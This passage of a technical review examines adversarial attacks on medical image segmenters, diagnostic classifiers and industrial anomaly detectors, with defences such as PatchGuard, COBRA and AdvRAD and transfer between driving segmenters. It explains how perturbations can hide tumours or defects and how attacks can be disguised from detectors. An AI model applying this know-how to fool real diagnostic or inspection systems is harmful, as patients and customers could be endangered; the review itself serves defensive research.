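| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

UNet and DenseNet perform equally well on clean scans but differ by 21 points under attack. Paschali and colleagues conclude that accuracy on clean data is not enough for choosing a model. Their averages combine very different attacks, though. DenseNet's Dice score fell to between 0.42 and 0.60 when the false mask erased the brain, but stayed around 0.8, only slightly below its clean score, when the mask enlarged a single structure.

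They also computed the perturbations on separately trained networks, so a white-box attack might have done more harm. But the perturbations were large by later standards. The brain-erasing attack had a mean squared error of 0.004, which corresponds to a typical change of about 16/255 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, twice the maximum that Malik and colleagues allowed.

Testing with weak attacks can make a medical model look safer than it is, as it does with driving models. In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) adapted AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, to three-dimensional segmentation. They tested it on the ten-task collection assembled by Simpson and colleagues, and concluded that earlier work had probably underestimated how vulnerable medical segmentation models are.

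### Volumes, Hounsfield units and small tumours

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that medical images differ too much from natural ones for attacks and defences to carry over directly. The results above suggest that white-box attacks do carry over, although the attacker's freedom, the meaning of the perturbation budget and the score that reveals the damage all change.

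A medical scan gives an attack more values to alter than a street photograph does. A BTCV scan has 80 to 225 slices of 512 by 512 voxels, or 21 to 59 million values, compared with about 6 million in a Cityscapes image. More values make an attack stronger because it changes each one in the direction that increases the model's error. If n values each change by ε and all have gradients of the same size g, the effects add up to nεg. With random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is only √n · εg. Malik and colleagues' networks read the scan in cubes of 96 voxels a side, so n is 884,736 and the computed change is about 940 times as effective as noise of the same size. This estimate holds only for small changes and ignores how the network's gradient varies, but it explains why noise lowered the score on BTCV by less than a point and PGD lowered it by 41.

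The overlap between cubes also complicates the attack slightly. Neighbouring cubes overlap by half in each direction, so most voxels belong to eight cubes, and the software blends the eight predictions. A change that fools the network in one cube must still cause an error after that cube's prediction is averaged with the other seven.

Each voxel of a CT scan has a single value in physical units, so one can calculate how much a perturbation budget can change the anatomy shown. Suppose a program displays a liver through a window from −160 to 240 Hounsfield units and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The window is 400 units wide, so ε = 8/255 allows each voxel to change by about 12.5 units. If the liver has a value of 60 and a tumour inside it has a value of 40, an attacker can lower the liver to 47.5 and raise the tumour to 52.5. The tumour is then 5 units brighter than the liver instead of 20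 units darker. Any lesion that differs from its surroundings by less than about 25 units can disappear in this way, so a radiologist could miss it too. An adversarial perturbation is supposed to fool the model while leaving the true anatomy visible, and a budget of 8/255 doesn't guarantee that for low-contrast lesions. With a window 2,000 units wide, the same budget could hide lesions that differ from their surroundings by up to about 125 units.

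Malik and colleagues scaled their CT scans to run from 0 to 1 but did not report the corresponding Hounsfield range, so readers need the code to convert their perturbation budget into physical units.

It also matters whether the attacker alters the scaled input or the scan itself. The 400-unit window sets everything below −160, including air, to 0. An attack on the scaled input may raise that 0 to 8/255. To get the same input by editing the original file, the attacker would have to raise the air from −1000 to about −147, a change of more than 850 units. CT files normally hold whole Hounsfield units, so very small changes can vanish when the file is saved, as they do in 8-bit photographs. In this window, a change of 0.25/255 is 0.4 units. MRI values have no comparable unit, so a budget there is a share of whatever range the software set for that scan.

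Targets in medicine can also be tiny. Take a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels, 262,144 in all, with a tumour that fills 0.2% of it, or 524 pixels. A decent segmenter might find 420 of them, miss 104 and wrongly mark another 100:

| | Before the attack | Tumour erased |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour pixels found | 420 | 0 |
| Tumour pixels missed | 104 | 524 |
| Healthy pixels marked as tumour | 100 | 0 |
| Pixel accuracy | 99.92% | 99.80% |
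| Tumour Dice | 0.80 | 0 |

The attack lowers pixel accuracy by an eighth of a percentage point, while the Dice for the tumour drops to zero. Averaging Dice over background and tumour also understates the damage. Background Dice stays at 0.999, so the mean would be 0.50 for a model that finds no tumour.

The Hecktor results look like a case of this. Under PGD, all six networks scored between 33 and 35, however much they differed on other data. Hecktor has two tumour classes, and if the average includes the background as a third, a network that misses every tumour scores about (100 + 0 + 0)/3 = 33. On this reading, Dice for the tumours alone fell from about 60 to about 1, and the 34 in the table above comes almost entirely from the background. The heart scans have three structures and a background, so a network that misses all three structures would score about 25, and the PGD scores there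 lie between 20 and 25.

### Diagnostic classifiers

Much of the belief that medical models are unusually fragile comes from tests on classifiers rather than segmenters. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked three classifiers, one each for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in close-up skin photographs. All three were binary classifiers that used ResNet-50 networks pretrained on everyday photographs.

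A perturbation budget of 1/255 was enough for PGD to cut accuracy from 91% to zero on the retina images, from 94% to zero on the X-rays, and from 88% to 0.4% on the skin images. The single-step FGSM was almost as effective on the retina and X-ray images but left the skin classifier at 30% accuracy.

Ma and colleagues compared different kinds of attack when they concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones. Their own attacks were untargeted, but the figure they gave for natural images, often more than 8/255, is for targeted attacks. On ImageNet, the usual benchmark of everyday photographs, causing a model to predict a chosen wrong class is far harder than causing any error, because there are a thousand classes. The two tasks are the same when there are only two possible diagnoses. Budgets under 1/255 can also be enough outside medicine. In tests by Matyasko and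 colleagues, PGD at 0.5/255 reduced an ordinary driving segmenter to 1.5% mIoU.

They also trained X-ray classifiers with three and four classes. FGSM at 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 16% with two classes, 10% with three and 3% with four. This fits the idea that more classes give an untargeted attack more ways to succeed, although clean accuracy also fell, from 94% to 84%. If the same is true of segmentation models, having fewer classes than the 19 in a street scene slightly protects medical models.

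Ma and colleagues offer two reasons for the fragility they found. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, and gradient maps show that the classifiers respond to large areas of it, including areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. The second, which they consider more important, is that the networks are too large for the task. ResNet-50 is built for everyday photographs with many kinds of object, and the patterns it learned from the medical images were simple by comparison. The loss around individual images also rose much more steeply for medical images than for natural ones, as one would expect if the network were too complex. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training smaller networks.

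More surprisingly, the attacks were easy to detect. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell attacked images from clean ones using *deep features*, the values in the network's second-to-last layer. These classifiers reached an AUROC of at least 98.65% for every attack and dataset. A method that measures how densely clean images of the same class surround the new image reached at least 99.29%. On natural images, such detectors often score below 80% against some of the same attacks.

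The abstract's figure of over 98% doesn't apply to every detector tested. One that used coarsely rounded deep features fell to 87% in the worst case. Another, based on the distances to an image's nearest neighbours, fell to 65% against FGSM on skin images, where the test set was built from only 107 clean images.

Ma and colleagues also trained a detector on one of four attacks and tested it on the other three, which it detected with an AUROC of 100%. They used the same underlying images for training and testing, so the training data included the clean version of every test image. The result shows that the four attacks leave similar traces, but it overstates how well the detector would work on images from new patients.

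Attacks on medical images may be detectable because of where they act. A clean medical image activates only a small part of the network's deeper layers, so the disturbance caused by an attack stands out. The attack also shifts the regions that drive the decision from the lesion to irrelevant tissue. In a picture of a cat, by contrast, an attack moved the decisive region from the ear to the face, so it stayed on the cat.

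Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, give a more exact account and draw a less comfortable conclusion from it. The last layer of a two-class network computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of features z_i, with weights w_i0 for class 0 and w_i1 for class 1. If the attacker wants class 1, the gradient of the loss J with respect to a feature is

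∂J/∂z_i = (1 − p_1)(w_i0 − w_i1).

The first factor is positive as long as the network is not fully certain of class 1, and the second is fixed once training ends, so their product never changes sign. Every step of every attack of this kind is therefore meant to push feature i in the same direction, and after enough steps its value is far outside the range found in clean images. With more than two classes, this holds only for features that count more towards the target class than towards any other.

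The argument applies to any two-class network, whatever its images show, so it can't by itself explain why attacks on medical images are easier to spot than attacks on natural images. To investigate the difference, Yao and colleagues ran a stress test in which an attack raised or lowered the average feature value as far as it could. Features of retinal photographs and chest X-rays moved much farther than those of natural images, so the same attack pushes a medical image farther out of the normal range.

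Because the features are easy to manipulate, an attack can also keep them within their normal range. Yao and colleagues added a term to existing attacks, the *hierarchical feature constraint*, that steers the features in every layer toward where those of clean images usually lie. An earlier version, *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020), covered retinal photographs and X-rays. The 2023 version added a set of three-dimensional scans, which were more vulnerable than the flat images. Yao and colleagues report that their attacks evaded a range of leading detectors with small perturbations, and did so better than other attacks designed to account for the detector.

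This makes the 98% figure much less reassuring, since it is for attackers who don't try to hide. Ma and colleagues had suggested that later attacks might exploit the diseased regions themselves and produce features that look normal.

In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) target the lesion. A U-Net outlines it, and they add the perturbation only inside the outline, while constraining the change to preserve the image's texture. The perturbation is meant to draw the classifier's attention away from the features it relies on. On skin and retina classifiers, they report more successful attacks, better transfer to unknown models and changes that are harder to see than with earlier methods.

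LatAtk uses a U-Net for segmentation, but it attacks classifiers. Li and colleagues did not test a version against tumour segmenters, though it would have a clear goal, since the lesion is both where the perturbation goes and what the attack must make the model miss. They do mention DEAttack, a gradient-free attack on medical segmenters. It alters a small number of pixels, using an evolutionary search to find those to which the output is most sensitive.

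### Computed attacks and poor-quality scans

Scans also have flaws that no attacker caused. Patients move, metal implants cause streaks, and low-dose scans are noisy. Robustness to these flaws is a different property from robustness to attack, though papers use the same word for both.

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) tests models against 40 kinds of degradation, 28 of them specific to medical imaging. None is an attack computed from a model's gradients. The segmenters it tests, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, are medical versions of the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose segmenter. They are a newer type of model than the six that Malik and colleagues trained from scratch. The paper sets the strength of each degradation by *structural similarity*, which is 1 for identical images. The mildest level has a similarity of 0.90 to 0.98, and the most severe 0.50 to 0.59.

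The segmenters lost little accuracy. Those with all their weights fine-tuned for the medical task had a clean IoU of around 0.9 and lost 0.025 on average. Those adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and keeps the originals fixed, lost 0.048 on average, and only 0.065 even at high severity. Brain MRI was the most stable dataset, with an average loss of 0.019, and endoscopy the least, with 0.050. Nine of the fifteen most damaging faults were specific to medicine, such as motion artefacts in retinal scans, so a benchmark designed for street photographs would have missed them.

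The attacked brain scans of Paschali and colleagues had a structural similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 to the originals, so they were distorted no more than images at the mildest level in *MedFM-Robust*. The attacks still lowered the three networks' Dice scores by 19 to 41 points. The two studies used different models and tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between their results. An attack is designed to align with the network's gradient, which an ordinary image fault seldom does, even when it ruins the look of a scan.

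Some attacks fall between the two. Chen, Bentley and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning*, trained a network to produce smooth deformations of an abdominal CT image and smooth shifts in its brightness. A second network judged whether the result looked like a real scan. The changes resemble natural differences between patients and scanners, but the training selects those that make a U-Net fail. Dice out of 100 fell as follows:

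| | Pancreas | Kidneys | Liver | Spleen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Deformation only | 70 | 82 | 75 | 70 |
| Brightness only | 68 | 88 | 50 | 47 |
| Both | 54 | 60 | 11 | 17 |

For the liver, the two changes together lowered the score by 84 points, more than the 64-point sum of their separate effects. Part of the loss from deformation may come from misaligned masks rather than errors by the U-Net. If an organ moves in the image, the expert's mask has to move with it, and Chen and colleagues don't mention adjusting the masks. Brightness shifts don't move the organs, and they lowered scores more than deformation did for every organ except the kidneys. This agrees with the later finding that VAFA's strength comes from low frequencies.

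Good performance under ordinary faults is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks, and it may not even predict which models are more robust. In the brain MRI tests, noise lowered SegNet's score the most, by 25 points compared with 10 for UNet, but attacks lowered UNet's score more than SegNet's.

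## Attacks on industrial inspection models

To fool an industrial anomaly detector, an attacker has to change its anomaly score. How hard that is depends on how the detector combines the scores of many small regions into one score for the whole part.

### From patches to a score

Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, write out the calculation that PatchCore made popular. For each patch of a new part, with features p_j, the detector records the distance to the most similar entry in M, the memory bank of patches from good parts:

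a_j = min over m in M of d(p_j, m).

PatchCore bases the score of the whole part on the largest of these distances, s = max a_j, because one bad patch is enough to make a part faulty. The detector that Khan and Krawczyk study averages the largest 1% of distances instead, which is ten patches out of 1,000.

Suppose a factory rejects every part that scores above 1.0, and each image has only six patches.

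| | Patch distances | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective part | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 | 1.4 | Rejected |
| Same part, worst patch lowered | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.2 | Rejected |
| Same part, three patches lowered | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | Passed |
| Good part | 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8 | Passed |
| Same part, one patch raised | 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 1.1 | 1.1 | Rejected |

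To hide the defect, the attacker has to bring every patch score above 1.0 below that threshold, whereas raising any one patch score above it is enough to get the good part rejected. All else being equal, a false alarm is therefore easier to cause than a missed defect, and a long scratch, which covers more patches, is harder to hide than a pinhole.

Averaging the largest distances makes false alarms harder to cause. If the score were the average of the three largest distances, the good part would score 0.63 before the attack, and an attacker who changed only the patch with a distance of 0.8 would have to raise that distance above 1.9.

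The attack itself is PGD with the score in place of the loss:

x_(t+1) = clip[x_t + y · α · sign(∇s(x_t))],

where y is +1 for a good part and −1 for a defective one. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, set this out for any detector that outputs a score. Earlier attacks, as far as they knew, had covered only autoencoders, which compress an image, rebuild it and use the rebuilding error as the score.

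### What the attack does to ordinary detectors

*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) ran the attack for 1,000 steps with a budget of 8/255. On MVTec AD, the attack lowered PatchCore's image-level AUROC from 99.1% to 3.9%.

PatchCore's AUROC of 3.9% means that the attack has almost reversed its ranking, by raising the scores of good parts and lowering those of defective ones. It is not the share of defects that PatchCore still catches. An anomaly detector is no better than guessing at an AUROC of 50% and worse than guessing below that, whereas a segmenter has lost all its useful output when its mIoU is near zero.

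A low AUROC also doesn't show whether the attack raised the scores of good parts or lowered those of defective ones. If the attack raised every good part's score to 5 and left the defective parts at 1.4, AUROC would be zero, yet the factory would still reject every defective part, so none would reach a customer. It would also reject all its good parts, which is expensive. Telling the two failures apart requires the rates of missed defects and false alarms at a threshold fixed before the attack.

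Two of the eight datasets are medical, which allows a comparison between fields under the same attack and budget. Head-CT has 200 head scan slices, and half of the slices show bleeding. BraTS2021 has 1,251 MRI cases with brain tumours marked, and Nafez and colleagues used one of its four scan types. The other six datasets show manufactured parts, fabrics and synthetic textures. The table gives image-level AUROC averaged over each group, first on clean images and then under attack.

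| Detector | Six industrial datasets | Two medical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91 → 4 | 92 → 6 |
| GLASS | 99 → 7 | 95 → 8 |
| GeneralAD | 98 → 13 | 89 → 11 |
| RODEO (hardened) | 66 → 7 | 87 → 63 |
| PatchGuard (hardened) | 87 → 70 | 96 → 86 |

In this comparison, the attack carries over between fields, and the type of image makes almost no difference for the three ordinary detectors. The type of image matters much more for the defences. RODEO, which combines adversarial training with artificial anomalies, keeps much of its accuracy under attack on the head scans but fails on the industrial images, where it was weak even without an attack.

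Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to driving in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*. They cut Cityscapes images into squares of 256 by 256 pixels and counted a square as anomalous if it contained a person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, traffic light or traffic sign. In ISIC2018, a set of skin photographs, they treated ordinary moles as normal and six other conditions as anomalous. They attacked every detector with 1,000 steps of PGD at 2/255, starting from ten random points. ZARND and their own COBRA are hardened detectors.

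| Dataset | PatchCore | ZARND | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD (industrial) | 99.1 → 7.2 | 71.6 → 30.1 | 89.1 → 75.1 |
| VisA (industrial) | 95.1 → 2.7 | 71.8 → 24.9 | 75.2 → 73.8 |
| DAGM (synthetic surfaces) | 93.6 → 1.9 | 64.5 → 17.2 | 82.4 → 56.8 |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 76.2 → 6.1 | 75.9 → 28.6 | 81.7 → 56.2 |
| ISIC2018 (skin) | 78.9 → 0.0 | 70.2 → 14.6 | 81.3 → 56.1 |

This is a controlled test of method transfer between the three fields, because the detector's design, the attack and the budget stay the same and only the images change. PatchCore fails in all three. However, the test does not measure segmentation, since even the street model only detects whether a square contains something unusual.

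COBRA is more robust on MVTec AD and VisA than on street scenes (Cityscapes) and skin images (ISIC2018), but only at small perturbation budgets. At 4/255, its AUROC is 56% on MVTec AD, 47% on Cityscapes and 49% on ISIC2018. At 8/255, all three scores are between 33% and 36%. A ranking of fields by robustness at 2/255 would therefore disappear at 8/255, the budget that most of the medical tests used.

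### Training on artificial defects

Adversarial training works poorly for anomaly detectors because their training sets contain only good parts. Engineers can train the model on good parts that an attack has made look defective, but they have no defective parts to disguise as good ones, so the model is deployed without any training on disguised defects.

Nafez and colleagues found that adversarial training, the usual remedy, helps PatchCore only a little. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 encoder, PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD was 92.3% on clean images and 14.3% under attack. That was seven points lower than with the original encoder on clean images, and ten points higher under attack. The result on BraTS2021 was similar, at 88.6% and 16.1%. Adding attacked images of good parts to the memory bank didn't help. One likely reason is that a real defect is more likely to match something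 in a bank full of slightly odd patches.

PatchGuard and COBRA both create the missing defects artificially. PatchGuard estimates which pixels of a good image belong to the object and draws a tilted rectangle around one of them, with sides between 5% and 30% of the image's. It then distorts everything inside the rectangle, for example with heavy noise or warping. Because the location of the distortion is known, each artificial defect comes with an exact mask.

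PatchGuard then trains a small vision transformer, a network that processes each image patch using information from all the others, to identify damaged patches. Training perturbs both the good images and the damaged ones with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. On MVTec AD, this gives an AUROC of 88.1% on unperturbed images and 71.1% under attack. The same model without adversarial training scores 94.7% and 12.9%, so the artificial defects alone offer almost no protection, but they help by giving adversarial training damaged examples to perturb.

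Another part of PatchGuard's gain comes from a term in the loss that makes each patch spread its attention over more of the image. Without it, the score under attack falls from 71.1% to 60.7%. This difference is better evidence for the term than Nafez and colleagues' mathematical argument, which gives an upper limit on the perturbation an attacker needs. Proving robustness would require a lower limit.

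COBRA creates artificial defects more crudely, by making at least two strong changes to an image, such as shuffling tiles, pasting squares or rotating it by a large angle. Some results may still look normal, so COBRA keeps only those that a statistical model of good images ranks among the least likely 5%. The full method scores 89.1% on clean MVTec AD images and 75.1% under attack. Without the artificial defects, it scores 57.6% and 10.8%.

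COBRA also changes how the network arranges images in feature space. Standard contrastive training pulls altered copies of one image together and pushes different images apart, even if both show good bottles. This second step doesn't help detection, which only requires a wide gap between good and defective parts. Mirzaei and colleagues added a term that pushes each good image away from its own damaged copy. The score under attack on MVTec AD rose from 58.7% to 68.2%, and to 75.1% when they also trained a classifier to separate good images from damaged ones.

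These gains look smaller when measured by the share of good parts rejected. At a threshold that catches 95% of the defective parts in MVTec AD, COBRA wrongly rejects 18.5% of the good parts on clean images and 36.8% under attack. Transformaly, an unhardened detector, rejects 41.6% on clean images and 99.7% under attack. These rates assume that someone resets the threshold for the attacked images, which a factory unaware of the attack would not do.

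Some results for single products suggest that the attacks weren't as strong as they could have been. COBRA's AUROC on carpets rose from 60.7% on clean images to 84.9% under attack, and PatchGuard's on capsules rose from 71.8% to 79.6%. An attack that works as intended never lowers the score of a good part or raises the score of a defective one, so it can't move a defective part from below a good one to above it, and AUROC can't rise. These attacks must have moved some scores the wrong way, which can happen when the gradient is misleading.

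Capping the carpet result at its clean value would lower COBRA's average by only 1.6 points. The greater concern is that the same fault may have weakened the attack on products whose AUROC did fall, and nobody can tell from the scores by how much. Other attacks give some reassurance. AutoAttack, which includes a method that needs no gradients, left COBRA at 77.0% on MVTec AD and PatchGuard at 70.8%, close to the results for PGD. Because one of AutoAttack's losses needs at least three class scores, both teams replaced that part with PGD.

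### Why cleaning the image also removes the defect

A factory could try to clean the image before detection instead of hardening the detector. DiffPure, a defence for classifiers, adds random noise to mask the adversarial perturbation, then restores the picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat afterwards, but in inspection the diffusion model is trained only on good parts, so it tends to remove a scratch along with the perturbation.

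Cao and colleagues ran images through DiffPure before passing them to CFA, a detector that on its own scores 99.2% on clean MVTec AD images and 0.2% under PGD at 2/255. They varied the amount of noise DiffPure adds, measured in steps out of 1,000.

| Noise steps | 5 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, clean images | 93.2 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 68.3 | 63.0 |
| AUROC, attacked images | 22.7 | 42.4 | 50.3 | 53.2 | 50.0 | 49.6 |

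If the purifier adds little noise, the perturbation survives. Adding more noise removes the perturbation but also erases the defects, so performance under attack never gets much above chance. A purifier trained on healthy scans would probably have the same trouble with small lesions, which also differ only slightly from its training data.

Their own detector, AdvRAD, takes advantage of this side effect. It adds noise to the image x, up to step k = 100,

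x_k = √ā · x + √(1 − ā) · n,

where n is random noise and ā is the share of the image's variance that remains at that step. The diffusion model estimates the noise in a single pass, and subtracting it gives a reconstruction. AdvRAD then scores the part by how much the reconstruction differs from the input. A good part comes back nearly unchanged, while a defective part comes back repaired, so the difference is large where the defect was. The diffusion model doesn't have to distinguish a perturbation from a scratch, because it is supposed to remove both.

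Under attacks with a perturbation size of 2/255, AdvRAD's AUROC fell from 93.9% to 81.1% on MVTec AD and from 96.3% to 81.3% on VisA. None of the five other detectors in the main comparison scored above 2.3% under attack on MVTec AD. AdvRAD did much worse than its average on some categories, falling to about 39% on both cables and pills.

AdvRAD's random noise also makes it harder to test, because the attacker gets a slightly different gradient on each run. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on VisA with gradients averaged over 20 runs, and the AUROC fell further, from 81.3% to 73.9%. They consider this drop slight, but the AUROC fell 21 points to 51.2% for cashews and ended at 46.2% for candles. Both scores are close to the 50% expected by chance, so under this attack the defence does not usefully rank defective items above normal ones for those two products.

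A version of AdvRAD that averages its score over noisy copies of the image has a guaranteed AUROC for perturbations up to a given length. Length here is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, and the largest tested was 0.2. The ordinary attack may change every value of a 256 by 256 colour image by 2/255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that perturbation has a length of about 3.5, roughly 17 times the largest length tested for the guarantee. Even at these smaller lengths, the guarantee varies by product. With the noise level that worked best for bottles, the guaranteed AUROC was 92.0% at a length of 0.1 and zero at 0.2.

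AnoDDPM, a medical forerunner of AdvRAD, uses specially structured noise to find tumours in brain scans. Cao and colleagues retrained it on MVTec AD and gave it AdvRAD's single-pass reconstruction. It scored 83.2% on clean images and 35.3% under attack. The general approach carried over from brain scans to factory parts, but the noise designed for tumours did not suit industrial defects.

The three defences do about equally well at small budgets. The table gives their AUROC on MVTec AD.

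| Defence | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA | 89.1 | 75.1 | 34.2 |
| AdvRAD | 93.9 | 81.1 | – |
| PatchGuard, trained at 2/255 | 90.1 | 80.3 | – |
| PatchGuard, trained at 8/255 | 88.1 | – | 71.1 |

Differences of a few points between these papers mean little, because their results for the same defence differ by more than that. Cao and colleagues measured an older defence, PrincipaLS, at 46.4% on clean MVTec AD images and 16.0% under attack with a budget of 2/255. Mirzaei and colleagues got 63.6% and 24.4% for the same defence, dataset and budget.

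### Detectors built from a few images

The defences above need a full set of images of defect-free products and a long training run. COBRA takes 95 hours to train on MVTec AD, compared with nine hours without adversarial training. Many newer detectors avoid training. They take a large general-purpose vision model, such as DINOv2, keep its weights fixed and fill the memory bank from a handful of these images. Khan and Krawczyk tested this approach with four images per product.

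They argue that such a detector is hard to attack directly because the gradient jumps when a change in the image switches a patch's nearest neighbour in the bank from one stored patch to another. They therefore trained a small network, the *DistanceProbe*, to use each patch's features to predict its distance to the bank. PGD then follows the probe's smooth gradients instead of the detector's own. The probe is a surrogate for only the scoring step, and the attacker still uses the real DINOv2 model.

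The jumps can't be an obstacle for every memory bank, because Nafez et al. and Mirzaei et al. both brought PatchCore below 8% by attacking its score. The probe may still make attacks easier when the bank holds patches from only four images. However, Khan and Krawczyk trained the probe only on patches from good parts, which lie close to the bank, so it has to extrapolate for a defective patch. An attack through the probe may therefore underestimate how easily a defect could be hidden.

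A 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 reversed the ranking of good and defective parts in MVTec AD. One part of the defence, *PatchShift*, shifts the image by a few pixels several times, scores every version and takes the median score for each patch. This helps because DINOv2 cuts its input into a fixed grid, and a perturbation computed for one grid position loses some of its effect at another. *FeaturePurifier*, a small network trained on the four good images and on noisy and attacked copies of them, then moves disturbed features back towards their clean values.

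Together they raised image-level AUROC under attack by about 27 points compared with the undefended detector, averaged over three industrial datasets, and lowered it by less than about three points on clean images. They improved defect localisation more, by about 51 points on a measure that weights every defective region equally. Khan and Krawczyk also report that the defence still works when the attacker knows about it.

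### Attacks on the defect map

Inspection is most similar to driving segmentation when the model has to mark the defect as well as reject the part. A factory with enough labelled defects can train an ordinary segmentation model, and attacks developed for driving models can then run on it unchanged. PatchGuard is close to such a model because it labels each patch as damaged or sound, but its training defects are artificial.

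Nafez and colleagues adapted SegPGD to work on PatchGuard's patches. SegPGD reduced the pixel-level AUROC on MVTec AD to 74.6%, while plain PGD with 1,000 steps reduced it to 73.8%. SegPGD can therefore be applied to inspection models, but it had no advantage over plain PGD in this test. This would be expected if SegPGD's main benefit is speed, since 1,000 steps give plain PGD time to catch up. SEA, which runs several segmentation attacks and keeps the worst result for the model, did slightly more damage, reducing the AUROC to 71.3%.

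Attacking the map and hiding the defect are different goals. The usual attack on a map raises the score of every sound patch and lowers that of every damaged one. Applied to the defective part in the earlier example, it might lower the scores of the three damaged patches to 0.6 and raise those of the three sound ones to 1.3. The map is then completely wrong, but the part scores 1.3 and the factory still rejects it. An attacker who wants the part to pass should lower the scores of the damaged patches and leave the others alone.

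Nafez and colleagues argue that the best attack on PatchGuard's map is also the best attack on its image score, which is the average of the five highest patch scores. The example shows that this is wrong for a defective part. They say that PatchGuard also withstands attacks aimed only at detection, but they don't report a separate score for the hiding attack on the map. Khan and Krawczyk's attack has the same conflict, because it raises the average score of sound patches while lowering that of damaged ones. An attack designed only to hide defects might get more of them past either defence.

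Nafez and colleagues also replaced PatchGuard's transformer with a U-Net, a network common in medical segmentation, and had it score every pixel. They kept the artificial defects and adversarial training. Of the models in these studies, this one most resembles a driving segmentation model.

| U-Net with adversarial training | Clean | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, whole image | 84.7 | 15.1 |
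| MVTec AD, per pixel | 85.4 | 17.8 |
| BraTS2021, whole image | 70.3 | 12.9 |
| BraTS2021, per pixel | 76.3 | 16.0 |

The U-Net failed on both factory parts and brain scans, despite the same training that kept the transformer at 71.1% on MVTec AD. This may be partly due to its settings, since Nafez and colleagues designed the rest of the method for the transformer and did not change it for the U-Net. The hardened PSPNet that Gu and colleagues attacked on Cityscapes did no better than the U-Net at the same attack budget.

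## Whether a finished perturbation works on another model or domain

Most of the attacks described so far on scans and manufactured parts used the target model's own gradients. A perturbation computed on a surrogate model does damage only if the two models' gradients agree to some extent.

A perturbation can do far more harm than random noise even if the surrogate's gradient agrees only slightly with the target's. By the same rough estimate as for CT scans, a perturbation computed on the target itself is √n times as effective as noise, where n is the number of values in the image. That is about 2,500 times for a Cityscapes image, which has 6.3 million colour values. If the surrogate's gradient has the same sign as the target's for 55% of the values, its perturbation has a tenth of the full effect, which is still 250 times the effect of noise. If the signs match no more often than chance,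 the perturbation does about as much harm as noise of the same size, so experiments on transfer need a random-noise control.

### From one driving segmenter to another

Early papers reported that perturbations made for one segmenter seldom fool another. In *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trace this view to the poor transfer of Dense Adversary Generation between network structures and to a 2018 finding by Arnab, Miksik and Torr that attacked images lose much of their effect at a different scale. However, the universal perturbation of Metzen and colleagues had already transferred from FCN-8s to PSPNet in 2017.

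Gu and colleagues disputed the general claim and looked for the causes of poor transfer. One is the number of attack steps, because with more steps a perturbation may start to exploit features that only the surrogate has. This began after about five steps on segmenters with a ResNet encoder, but had not begun after 10,000 on a segmenter with the older VGG encoder. They attribute the difference to ResNet's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

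The other cause is scale, because segmentation networks combine features computed at several sizes and each design does so differently. PSPNet scored 2.2% mIoU on attacked images when it processed them at their original size, but 56.1% at three-quarters of that size and 64.0% at half. A perturbation that stops working after a resize on the network it was made for is unlikely to work on one that handles scale differently.

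Their remedy, *dynamic scaling*, resizes the attacked image and its labels by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at each of 1,000 steps, so the perturbation has to work at many sizes. The table shows the mIoU remaining on Cityscapes with a perturbation budget of 0.03, just under 8/255.

| Made on | Tested on | Clean | Fixed size | Dynamic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN8s, VGG16 encoder | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 63.5 | 21.8 | 3.8 |
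| FCN8s, VGG16 encoder | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 63.0 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 63.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 63.0 | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | FCN8s, VGG16 | 59.3 | 24.1 | 10.5 |

Even the fixed-size attack removed more than half of each model's score. But this baseline is generous because it uses the number of steps that worked best on the targets, which a real attacker could not observe.

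Adversarial training protected against these attacks far better than it protects against attacks with full access to the model. An adversarially trained PSPNet scored 73.5% on clean images and 66.9% under the dynamic-scaling attack from FCN8s.

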